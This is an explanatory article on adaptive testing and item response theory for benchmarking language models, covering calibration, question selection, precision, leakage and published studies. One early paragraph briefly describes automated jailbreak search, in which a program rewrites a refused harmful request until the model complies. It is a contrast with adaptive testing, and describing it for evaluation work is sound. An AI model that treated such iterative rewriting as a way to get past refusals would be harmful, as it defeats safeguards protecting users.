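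The operator can't just delete those 400 questions, because a weaker model might fail some of the 310 and a stronger one might solve some of the 90. Adaptive testing instead picks questions for each model based on its answers so far, as some computerised exams do for people. A model that keeps answering correctly gets harder questions, and one that keeps failing gets easier ones. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the aim as skipping questions on which a model would almost certainly do well or badly.

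### Other things that people call adaptive

Dynamic evaluation, as in Fudan University's LLMEval-3, also gives different models different questions, but a weak model gets the same mix as a strong one.

Safety testers also use "adaptive" to describe automated attack search. A program sends a harmful request, reads the refusal, rewrites the request and tries again until the model complies or the program runs out of attempts. Each step depends on the model's last reply, as in adaptive testing, but the program is looking for a failure and does not place the model on a scale of difficulty. Running the search for longer can raise the number of failures found but never lower it, whereas a longer adaptive test gives a more precise score that is as likely to go up as down.

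The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool can end a test early, as adaptive tests do, but it does not use a model's answers to choose harder or easier questions.

### The probability of a right answer

If two models answer different questions, their percentages of right answers aren't comparable. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, solves this problem by estimating how hard each question is. Its simplest version has one parameter per item. Every model has an ability, θ, every item has a difficulty, δ, and both are numbers on the same scale:

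P(correct) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three points higher. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so its designers usually give the models used to estimate the difficulties an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average, as Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing*.

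The two-parameter version adds discrimination, a, which controls how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker models:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − δ)).

If an item has a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one point above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of getting it right, and a model one point below has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item barely separates the two models.

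Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that stronger models do worse on the item than weaker ones. *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing* (Song and Flach, 2021) describes such items as tricky. Often the stored answer is wrong. Zhuang and colleagues report that when researchers inspected 60 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, those with negative discrimination were much more likely to contain errors. An operator can therefore use discrimination estimates to find faulty questions as well as to choose good ones.

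The three-parameter version allows for guessing. It adds c, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − δ)).

For a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% if c were zero. In *A visual guide to item response theory*, Partchev (2004) finds it unconvincing to treat guessing as a property of the question, since the test-taker does the guessing. With language models, contamination can also raise the estimate of c. Zhuang and colleagues put answers or hints for half the questions in three benchmarks into the models' prompts, and the estimates of c were much higher for those questions than for the rest.

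More parameters usually fit the data better, but an operator has to estimate them all. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the estimates for a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages. On a scale where 1 means that every language puts the items in the same order, difficulty scored 0.54 and discrimination 0.19. The one-parameter version, which CAISI uses to combine scores, avoids relying on discrimination, the less stable estimate. It is also easier to explain to a developer that is unhappy with its result, because if two models answer the same questions, the one with more right answers always gets the higher ability estimate. In the two-parameter version, the estimate also depends on which questions each model got right.

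### How much one question can reveal

Fisher information measures how much an answer is likely to help in estimating ability. An answer is informative if it pushes the estimate a long way. In the one-parameter version, the slope of the log-likelihood, which measures that push, is 1 − p after a right answer and −p after a wrong one, where p is the probability of a right answer. Fisher information is the average of the squared push:

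p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. If p is close to 1, the model will probably answer correctly, which changes the ability estimate little. A wrong answer would change the estimate a lot but is unlikely.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Probability of a right answer, if the item is easier / harder | Information | Items needed to match one perfectly matched item |
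|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% / 2% | 0.018 | 14 |

Small mismatches cost little, so a test doesn't need a question of exactly the right difficulty. Large ones are expensive.

In the two-parameter version, the information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination. Because a is squared, a matched item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as four with a discrimination of 1. Guessing reduces the information, by 40% (from 0.25 to 0.15) for a matched four-option item with a discrimination of 1. Such an item is most informative about models whose ability is slightly above its difficulty.

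Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) show how the best questions change with ability in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They simulated a model that improves steadily during training and calculated how informative each question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, would be at each stage. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end, so no single short list would have worked throughout.

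The tester adds up the information from every question to find the precision of the whole test. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

### Calibrating the bank

Before the first adaptive test, the operator has to estimate the difficulty of every item in the bank. It does this by giving the items to many models and finding the difficulty values that best explain which models got which items right, a process called calibration. Human opinions of difficulty are a poor substitute. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of asking whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, which GPT-4o and most other models of the time got wrong.

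Researchers have mostly used answers that others had already collected. Hofmann and colleagues used the answers of 102 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used the answers of more than 3,000 models from the same site for their system, ATLAS. They removed items that more than 95% of the models got right and items whose results had almost no relation to the models' total scores. They then split each bank into parts of at least 100 items and calibrated the parts separately, which took far less computing. Since every model had answered every part, they could use the models' abilities to put all the parts on one scale.

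A government that keeps its questions secret has no such archive. If it calibrates 1,000 questions on 100 models, it must collect 100,000 answers. An adaptive test that skips 900 questions per model would save that many answers after about 111 more models. Calibration requires no extra answers if the operator would have run the full test on those first 100 models anyway, but few government testers examine that many.

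Calibration also makes it hard to use fresh questions, because a question's difficulty is unknown until models have answered it. BAAI's team found that its new questions went out of date within months, and by the time enough models had answered them for calibration, some would already have been in training data. Human exam boards mix a few unscored new questions into each live test and use the answers to calibrate them. A model tester could do the same, but the developers of closed models could then see the new questions before they counted towards scores.

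### From the first question to the last

With a calibrated bank, the test runs as a loop:

1. The program starts from a prior, an assumption about the model's ability before it has answered anything. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because that is how abilities were scaled in calibration.
2. It calculates the information in every unused item at the current estimate and asks the most informative one.
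3. It marks the answer and updates the estimate using all the answers so far.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

The prior is necessary early on. Without it, a model that has answered every question correctly would get an infinite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. The prior keeps the estimate reasonable, and its influence fades as the model answers more questions.

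Testers have made different choices within this loop. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a study of medical questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) describe a production data-analysis agent that tens of thousands of people use each month.

| Test | First question | Later questions | When it stops |
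|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Most informative | Most informative | After a set number, from 10 to 500 |
| Li and colleagues | Difficulty closest to 0 | Random choice from the five most informative | At a standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, after 30 to 500 questions |
| *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* | Random | Most informative | At a set criterion, such as a target standard error |
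| She and Lin | Most informative for an ability of 0 | Most informative | After a set number |

Always asking the most informative question makes a test predictable. Every model starts with the same question, and models that give the same right and wrong answers see the same questions throughout. A developer that entered several models could soon collect the questions the test uses most. Choosing at random from the five most informative questions protects the question bank a little better and usually makes the test only slightly less informative.

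Fisher information also works less well early in a test, when the ability estimate is still rough, because it identifies the item that would be best if that estimate were right. Song and Flach also tried Kullback–Leibler information, which compares the answers expected at the current estimate with those expected at other abilities in a range around it, and so favours items that would be useful across the whole range. The two methods tend to choose the same items once the estimate is close to the true ability.

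A stopping rule based on the standard error gives all models similarly precise scores, but some models need more questions. A fixed budget makes the cost predictable but leaves some models' scores less certain. An operator that only needs to know whether a model is above a threshold can stop sooner, once the threshold falls outside the score's margin of error.

An adaptive test has to grade each answer before it can choose the next question, whereas OpenCompass can put many questions to a model at once and grade the answers later. An adaptive test may therefore take longer even if it asks far fewer questions. It also needs a reliable grader, since a wrong mark affects both the score and the choice of later questions.

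### Three questions, worked through

Suppose a bank has one item at each half-point of difficulty (…, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0, …), and the program uses the one-parameter version with a standard normal prior. As its estimate, it takes the most probable ability given the prior and the answers, as Hofmann and colleagues do. With this prior, the estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

θ = (number of right answers) − (number of right answers expected at θ).

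The ability estimate starts at 0, so the program first picks the item with a difficulty of 0. The model answers correctly, so the equation becomes θ = 1 − σ(θ), which gives a new estimate of about 0.40.

The unused item closest to 0.40 has a difficulty of 0.5. The model gets this right too, and the estimate rises to 0.76, because two right answers are more than one would expect from a model with an ability of 0.40.

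The nearest unused item now has a difficulty of 1.0, and the model gets it wrong. At θ = 0.50, the probabilities of a correct answer on the three items are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38, so the expected number of correct answers is 1.5. The model got two right, and 2 − 1.5 = 0.50, which equals θ, so the new estimate is 0.50.

| Item's difficulty | Chance of a right answer beforehand | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
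|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prior only) | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 48% | Right | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 44% | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.76 |

At an ability estimate of 0.50, the three items provide information of 0.235, 0.250 and 0.235, and the prior adds 1, for a total of 1.72. The standard error is the inverse square root of that total, about 0.76. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.0 to 2.0, which still covers most of the range in which models normally fall.

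Li and colleagues use the average of the probable abilities instead of the single most probable one. After the first right answer, the average is 0.41 and the most probable ability is 0.40, so the choice makes little difference here.

The model got two of its three questions right, or 67%, but She and Lin point out that the raw pass rate in an adaptive test need not resemble the result on the full benchmark, because the program picks questions that are informative rather than representative. In a well-matched test, both strong and weak models get about half their questions right. To estimate a score on the full benchmark, the operator adds the model's predicted results on the questions it was not asked. Suppose the full benchmark had only two more questions, with difficulties of −0.5 and 1.5. At an ability of 0.50, the model has a 73% chance of getting the first right and a 27% chance of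 getting the second right, so its predicted result is 2 + 0.73 + 0.27 = 3 out of 5, or 60%.

### How many questions a precise score needs

A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3², or 11.1. The prior supplies 1, and each perfectly matched item supplies 0.25, so the test needs 10.1/0.25, or about 41 questions. A standard error of 0.1 requires 396. If the matched items have a discrimination of 2, 11 questions are enough for a standard error of 0.3. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* converts the standard error into reliability with the formula 1 − SE². Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, and a standard error of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.91.

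That figure applies only to groups of models as varied as the calibration group. If two models each have a standard error of 0.3, their abilities must differ by about 0.83 before the gap is clearly more than luck. On questions where one model gets 50% right, the other would have to get about 70%. The leading models on most leaderboards are much closer, so an operator would need far more than 41 questions to rank them.

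The number of questions an adaptive test saves over a fixed test depends on the model's ability. With a one-parameter bank whose difficulties follow the standard normal distribution, a model of average ability would need about 49 randomly selected questions to reach a standard error of 0.3, compared with 41 in a perfect adaptive test. A model three standard deviations above average would need about 170 randomly selected questions. Adaptive testing therefore helps most with models at the extremes, such as the newest ones. But only about six of every 1,000 questions in that bank would have a difficulty above 2.5, so the benefit for the strongest models depends on people writing enough hard questions.

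The bank in the worked example would run out much sooner. After three questions, the closest unused items are one point away from the estimate. Even if the model answered all 13 items from −3 to 3, the standard error at an ability of 0.50 would be about 0.59. A bank for adaptive testing needs many questions at each level, especially at the levels where the operator wants to tell models apart.

### One ability, or several

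These calculations assume that a single ability determines a model's chance of answering each question correctly. In the one- and two-parameter versions, a model with higher ability must have a better chance on every question with positive discrimination. Real models often break this rule. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 questions, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on a type of logic puzzle.

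A full benchmark averages out such differences, but a 41-question adaptive test may not. The program selects questions only by difficulty and discrimination, so it could happen to pick many adjective questions and few logic puzzles. OpenBuddy would then score higher for a reason that had little to do with its overall strength. The two models might also get different mixtures of tasks.

Models can differ in ways that are much less meaningful than a talent for logic. Luo and colleagues found two versions of the model Mistral 7B that scored almost the same on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. A short test with too many questions whose correct answer is A would favour the first version.

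An operator can reduce the problem by running a separate adaptive test for each capability, or by requiring a fixed number of questions from each task. It can also estimate several abilities for each model and choose questions that improve the least certain estimate. Estimating several abilities worked better than estimating one for She and Lin, but worse for Hofmann and colleagues, who had far fewer models to learn from than She and Lin had test runs. The high correlations between benchmarks suggest that a single ability is often a fair approximation when models differ widely in strength. It is less reliable for ranking models of similar strength, because small differences in skills can change their order.

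### Answers that come in groups

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. Without this assumption, the program can't simply add up the information from each question.

People break the assumption that answers are independent when they get tired or learn from earlier questions. A model that starts a new session for each question does neither, but its answers can still be linked. If several questions use the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong. The same can happen with rewordings of one question or problems that depend on the same trick. LLMEval-3 averages almost three versions of each original question, so a question bank like it would need special care.

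The standard error will be too small, even if the estimate is not biased on average. Suppose the 41 questions came in groups of three that a model always got right or wrong together. They would provide about as much evidence as 14 separate questions. The true standard error would be about 0.47, but the program would report 0.3 and stop the test.

Adaptive selection can worsen the problem of questions that differ only in wording, because they tend to have similar difficulties. When one of them is the best match for the model, the others are good matches too, and the program may ask them one after another. The simplest remedy is to label related questions and let the program use only one from each group.

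### Difficulties that change

The operator calibrates the question bank on existing models and then uses it to test new ones, which assumes that the questions' difficulties stay the same. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that ability estimates are comparable between groups only under certain conditions, one of which is stable item behaviour. Contamination can break this assumption. If the answer to a hard question has leaked into the training data of newer models, the question has become easy for them, but the program still scores a right answer as if the question were hard. New training methods can also make some types of question easier while leaving others just as hard.

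Li and colleagues calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, using ARC, a set of school science questions. The average error in the ability estimates was a third to a half higher than when they calibrated on a random selection of models. That is a modest loss of accuracy, but the later models were probably not very different from the earlier ones.

If every item has become half a point easier for a new model, its estimate will be nearly half a point too high. The reported standard error won't reflect this, because it covers only chance variation in the answers and is calculated as if the difficulty ratings were correct. A longer test would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

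An operator can check for drift by occasionally giving a new model 200 questions chosen at random from the bank and comparing its score with the one predicted from its estimated ability. If the prediction is 70% and the model gets 82%, the gap is too large to be chance, and the operator should recalibrate the bank with recent models before using it again. If only some questions have become easier, the operator should check those for leaks.

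## Checking whether adaptive testing works on models

Researchers can check adaptive testing by comparing a model's result on a short adaptive test with its result on the whole benchmark. Four projects did this in 2025 and 2026. In general, a few dozen well-chosen questions came close to the full result. It is less clear how much adaptive selection helped, because a few dozen questions chosen at random often come nearly as close.

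### How the researchers set up the tests

Li and colleagues tested their system, ATLAS, on five public benchmarks. For each one, they calibrated the questions on 90% of the models whose answers they had and used the other 10% as test-takers. When ATLAS chose a question, it looked up the model's recorded answer instead of asking the model again.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues used the Rasch model, the one-parameter version of IRT. They built their method into HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating language models. To check the calibration, they predicted answers they had held back. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the Rasch model gave the right one a higher probability of being correct 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They demonstrated the adaptive test itself on only one model, Llama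 3.1 8B, and one dataset.

The medical study, *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took its difficulty ratings from human test-takers. Its questions came from a secret national examination that more than 40,000 Chinese medical undergraduates had taken.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* extended the method to answers scored between 0 and 1, such as summaries and translations. It calibrated questions on 17 models, ranked four others, and repeated this with five different groups of four.

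| Project | Question bank | Calibrated on | Models tested adaptively | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five benchmarks of 627 to 5,600 questions | 3,467 to 4,680 models | 386 to 521 | 30 to 89 on average |
| Truong and colleagues | 22 datasets, over 78,000 questions | 183 models | 1 | Up to 200 |
| *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* | 2,815 secret questions | Over 40,000 students | 38 | 37 on average |
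| *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* | Five datasets of 817 to 2,000 questions | 17 models at a time | 20, in groups of four | About 22 on average |

### How close a short test comes

On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, on a scale where 1 is roughly the standard deviation among models. Li and colleagues claim a reduction of "up to 90%", which understates this result because 41 questions are less than 1% of the bank. The 90% matches the system's upper limit of 500 questions per model.

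If abilities follow a normal distribution, an error of 0.157 would move a model in the middle of the 386 tested on HellaSwag by about 24 places, because many models there have similar abilities. It would move a model two standard deviations above average by only about three places.

Li and colleagues also argue that ability estimates rank models better than the percentage of right answers does, because they take account of which questions each model solved. Ranking by ability instead moved 23% of models more than ten places on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 31% on HellaSwag. But each ranking covers around 4,000 models, so ten places is about 0.25% of the list, and the two methods give mostly similar rankings.

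The first version of the ATLAS paper reported that 3.2–5.7% of questions had negative discrimination. One question in WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, had a discrimination of −0.43 even though 89% of models got it right. The team argued that IRT handles such questions automatically, because a question's weight depends on the square of its discrimination, and 0.43² is only about 0.18. This works for weakly negative questions, but squaring removes the minus sign, so a question with a discrimination of −1.5 would look highly informative and the program would choose it early. An operator has to remove such questions before testing starts, and both ATLAS and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* include a filter for this.

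### Adaptive selection against simply asking less

Most of the advertised reduction in questions comes from accepting a less precise score. The medical team simulated 3,600 test-takers and stopped each test at a standard error of 0.316. Adaptive tests needed 58 questions on average, and tests with randomly chosen questions needed 89. Random selection alone would therefore have used 97% fewer questions than the full bank of 2,815, and adaptive selection used 98% fewer. It is fairer to say that the adaptive test needed about a third fewer questions than the random one.

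Other comparisons also show a moderate benefit. On WinoGrande, ATLAS used 70 questions to match the accuracy of a fixed set of 133 chosen by other researchers. In Stanford's demonstration, the adaptive test had clearly lower error than random selection over the first 200 questions.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* compared three ways of choosing questions at the same cost. Its average scores on Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree, imply that the adaptive method put about 88% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 86% for a fixed set of questions chosen to separate models and 81% for random questions. Across nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, the adaptive method and the fixed set each did best in four, and random selection did best in one. An operator that wants a simpler test could get most of the benefit of adaptive testing from a good fixed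 set, at least when the new models resemble those used to choose it.

### A ranking that looks too good

The medical study reports a correlation of 0.988 between the adaptive and full-bank estimates. It also reports that the two tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order, which is very unlikely. On the full bank, 14 of the 37 neighbouring pairs of models differ by 0.02 or less. The adaptive estimates have standard errors of about 0.3, so the order within each of those pairs should be close to random.

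Some of the published estimates also don't fit the models' answers. Qwen2.5-3B got 62.5% of its adaptive questions right and received an estimate of −0.24, while Qwen2.5-7B got only 43.5% right but received a higher estimate of −0.10. Differences in question difficulty could cause this, but most questions in this bank are about equally hard. The same reversal occurs with two larger Qwen models. Accidentally sorting the column of adaptive estimates separately from the rest of the table would produce both oddities, though there may be another explanation.

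If that is what happened, the correlation of 0.988 is too high. The study also reports a correlation of 0.912 between the models' percentages of right answers on the two tests. This figure doesn't depend on the suspicious column and is still good for 37 questions. The average test time clearly fell, from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

### Ranking models and admitting ties

A buyer often wants to know which of several models is best and doesn't need a precise estimate of each one's ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* therefore concentrates its questions on models with similar estimates and stops testing those that are clearly ahead or behind. When two models are too close to call, the program can question either one, so its choice depends on price as well as uncertainty, and it tends to pick the cheaper model. This took 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than giving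 every model an adaptive test of equal length, and the ranking was only slightly worse.

The paper reports 99% accuracy with 2% of the questions, counting only the pairs of models that the method was at least 95% confident about. The method reported ties in 51% of pairs, compared with 26% for the full datasets. Out of 100 pairs, it would therefore rank about 49, nearly all correctly, and report 51 as ties, about half of which a full test could separate. On a dataset for finding personal information in text, it reported ties in 61% of pairs, compared with 7% for the full test.

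Reporting a tie is more honest than guessing, but a government choosing between two products may still need to know which is better, and then the models have to answer more questions. The 95% confidence level also applies to each pair separately. If five models were equally good, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference in at least one of the four neighbouring pairs would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18%. With 20 models it would be about 62%.

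The 2% also leaves out calibration. The researchers ran 17 models at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's replies are, so they needed 68 full runs for each group. Each later test saves about 98% of a run, so it takes about 70 tests to save as much computation as calibration used. An operator that calibrated at one setting would reach that point much sooner, but would have less data for estimating the difficulties.

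### Telling the best models apart

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at whether existing benchmarks contain the right questions for telling strong models apart. They used OpenCompass to collect 12 models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Two of the researchers work at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped draft China's national standard for testing large models.

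Their version of IRT has four parameters for each question. Besides difficulty, discrimination and guessing, it includes feasibility, d, the highest chance of success that even a very strong model can have:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − δ)).

A question with a wrong stored answer might have a feasibility close to zero. Two neural networks, one for models and one for questions, estimate all these numbers together.

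The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, whereas the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities above 3.0. The team concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models. It then chose the 1,000 questions with the most Fisher information and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human votes. For the strong models, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.90 using these 1,000 questions and 0.24 using all 41,871. These figures correspond to seven models, which form 21 pairs. The short test ordered 20 of the pairs the same way as the voters, and the full set ordered 13 the same way.

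Every model got the same 1,000 questions, so this striking improvement isn't a test of adaptive selection. The team also chose the questions using answers from the same models it then ranked, which makes agreement with voters easier to achieve. That agreement might be weaker for new models.

The method also has too little data for the number of parameters it estimates. Twelve models gave about 500,000 answers, and the networks had to estimate nearly 170,000 question parameters from them, or about one for every three answers. With so few answers per question, it is hard to tell a very difficult question from an unfair one, because strong models fail both. If the method attributes many failures to low feasibility, it will underestimate how hard the questions are. TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, was rated both the most difficult benchmark and the least feasible. The shortage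 of hard questions is probably real, but the gap between 1.0 and 3.0 may exaggerate it.

### Older calibration models and stronger new ones

An operator may test models from companies that were not in the calibration group. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* recreated this by calibrating on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranking three from Mistral, Alibaba and Amazon. The adaptive method averaged a τ of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for a fixed set of questions and 0.58 for random questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly the reverse order, with no sign of a problem. The adaptive test did much better because it could adjust its choice of questions. Li and colleagues also held back whole families of models from calibration and concluded that their difficulty estimates transferred reasonably well.

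This is encouraging, although three models are a very small sample. None of the experiments tested models close to today's best, and the strongest in the medical study were OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Recalibrating the bank can correct for drift, but it doesn't help if a model's ability is above the difficulty of every question. The hardest question in the medical bank had a difficulty of 1.44, while o1 had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank. Its adaptive test took 73 questions, compared with about 23 for models near the middle of the scale, because even the most informative question available was too easy for o1 and each answer gave less information about its ability.

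The test cannot measure the ability of a model that answers every question correctly. Suppose each question has a difficulty of 1.44. With the one-parameter version and the standard normal prior, the model's estimated ability is 3.7 after 41 questions and 4.5 after 100. The estimate rises because the test gets longer, and the model's true ability could be far higher than either figure. The operator should report such a score as a lower limit and write harder questions.

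### Leaked and overused questions

A hard question can look easy if it leaked before calibration. Suppose a question has a true difficulty of 1, so that an average model has a 27% chance of answering it correctly. If half of the calibration models have seen the answer and always get it right, the overall success rate is about 63%, and calibration will put the question's difficulty at around −0.55. A new model that hasn't seen the answer will then lose a lot for failing a question rated as easy, so the leak penalises honest developers as well as helping others.

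ATLAS's filter for very easy questions would catch a leak that reached almost every model. Partial leaks are harder to find. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for questions with unusually high guessing rates, and they found many, especially in multiple-choice benchmarks. But a badly written question whose wrong options are easy to rule out would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read the suspicious questions.

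Calibrating a secret question bank on medical students avoids the problem, because leaks to models cannot affect the students' results. But the operator then has to assume that questions that are hard for the students are also hard for models. The medical team checked that its questions fitted the IRT assumptions, but only with the students' answers.

Adaptive tests can also reuse their best questions so often that models may memorise them. Li and colleagues say that memorising the ATLAS banks would be practically impossible, because the average question appeared in fewer than 10% of tests. But some averages in their table are slightly above 10%, and the figures don't fit their definition. If every model answers 41 of the 5,600 questions in the HellaSwag bank, the average question should appear in 0.7% of tests, but the reported average is 4–7%. The average probably leaves out questions that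 no model received. In that case, the 41-question tests used only about 600 of the 5,600 questions.

A developer that entered ten models could then see up to about 300 questions, half of all the questions in use. Versions of the same model would share more questions, so the developer would see fewer, but these would be the ones the next version was likely to get. Two ATLAS tests shared 16–27% of their questions on average, above the 10–15% that Li and colleagues give as the usual upper limit for good practice. The operator could spread use more widely by choosing from the best 50 questions instead of the best five, and could retire questions after a set number of appearances.

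Publishing the questions' difficulties adds to the risk. Truong and colleagues released them for all 22 datasets, so anyone can run an adaptive test without calibrating the questions first. A developer can also run the selection program to find out which questions a model of a given strength will probably receive. This does little harm when a benchmark is already public, but an operator with a secret question bank should keep its difficulties secret too.

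### Different questions for different models

Developers may object that their model got harder questions than a rival's. The difficulty estimates are supposed to correct for this, and the experiments suggest that they usually work well enough for models of clearly different strength. Errors in the estimates matter more when the models are close. A question that is harder than its rating affects both models if they take the same test, but it may affect only one in an adaptive test.

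The operator can give two closely ranked models the same questions before publishing their order. If it scores them with the one-parameter version of item response theory, the losing developer can check the result by counting correct answers. ATLAS uses three parameters. On WinoGrande, it gave two models ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6 although both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, because the higher-scoring model solved harder and more discriminating questions. The developer of the lower-scoring model could reasonably ask to see the calibration data.

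### Long agent tasks

The four projects tested models on short questions and texts. Adaptive testing would save most on long agent tasks, but there are too few of these tasks and too little calibration data for them. Some agent benchmarks have fewer than the 41 tasks that even a perfectly matched test needs to reach a standard error of 0.3.

Suppose an operator calibrates 100 agent tasks on 20 models, and each task uses ten million tokens per model, for a total of 20 billion tokens. If an adaptive test then skips 59 tasks, it saves 590 million tokens per model, so the operator breaks even after 34 more models. By then, some tasks would probably be too easy. CAISI already saves money in a related way, by estimating some scores from a subset of tasks.

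Partial credit might help more. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, discrimination for the graded scores ranged from 1.39 to 4.67, so one well-matched answer gave as much information as between 2 and 22 right-or-wrong answers with a discrimination of 1. Those scores mostly measured how closely a text resembled a reference, so the result may not hold for agent tasks. Still, recording how many stages of a network attack an agent completed should give more information than recording only whether it finished.

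The program could also choose the task that gives the most information for its cost, an extension that the same paper leaves for future work. But it would tend to pick short tasks, and AISI's experiments with larger token budgets suggest that the newest models differ most from older ones on long tasks. The operator would need to reserve part of the budget for long tasks, even if they seemed to give less information for their cost.

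### What government platforms say and do

HELM's use of adaptive testing is documented, but HELM belongs to a university. It is unconfirmed whether any government-backed platform chooses questions adaptively in its published evaluations.

The claim is easiest to test for FlagEval, because BAAI says it is "exploring the use of AI techniques" in evaluation. That is a statement of intent, and the use it has described is AI-assisted grading, which doesn't require choosing each question based on earlier answers.

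From what BAAI has documented, it appears to use fixed tests. In the basic example in BAAI's *FlagEvalMM Documentation*, the user names a task file for MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and the software runs it. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, Qin and colleagues also gave every model the same questions. BAAI criticised static tests in a 2024 post on Hugging Face, but it responded by starting debates between models.

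Other state-backed operators also document methods that do not select questions adaptively. OpenCompass grades answers only after the model has finished the benchmark, and AISI's optstop decides only when to end a run. The medical study comes closest to a state adaptive test because a national examination body supplied the questions, but researchers at Peking University ran it as an experiment.

A platform that claims to use adaptive testing would need to publish how it calibrated its questions, how it chose the first question and later ones, and how it decided when to end a test. It should also publish the standard error of each model's score and the number of questions each model answered.

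China's national standard may discourage operators from trying adaptive testing, because it requires at least 200 test items for each ability. A bank of 200 items might satisfy the rule even if each model answered only 41 of them, but the standard has no procedure for tests in which different models answer different items. A later edition could add such a procedure, since the work by Zhou and colleagues shows that staff at one of the institutes that drafted the standard are studying IRT.

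## Combining results into one score

After testing, CAISI uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The most disputed example is its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, compared with 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

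### Nine benchmarks in five domains

The table shows the percentage scores that went into the result.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
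| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

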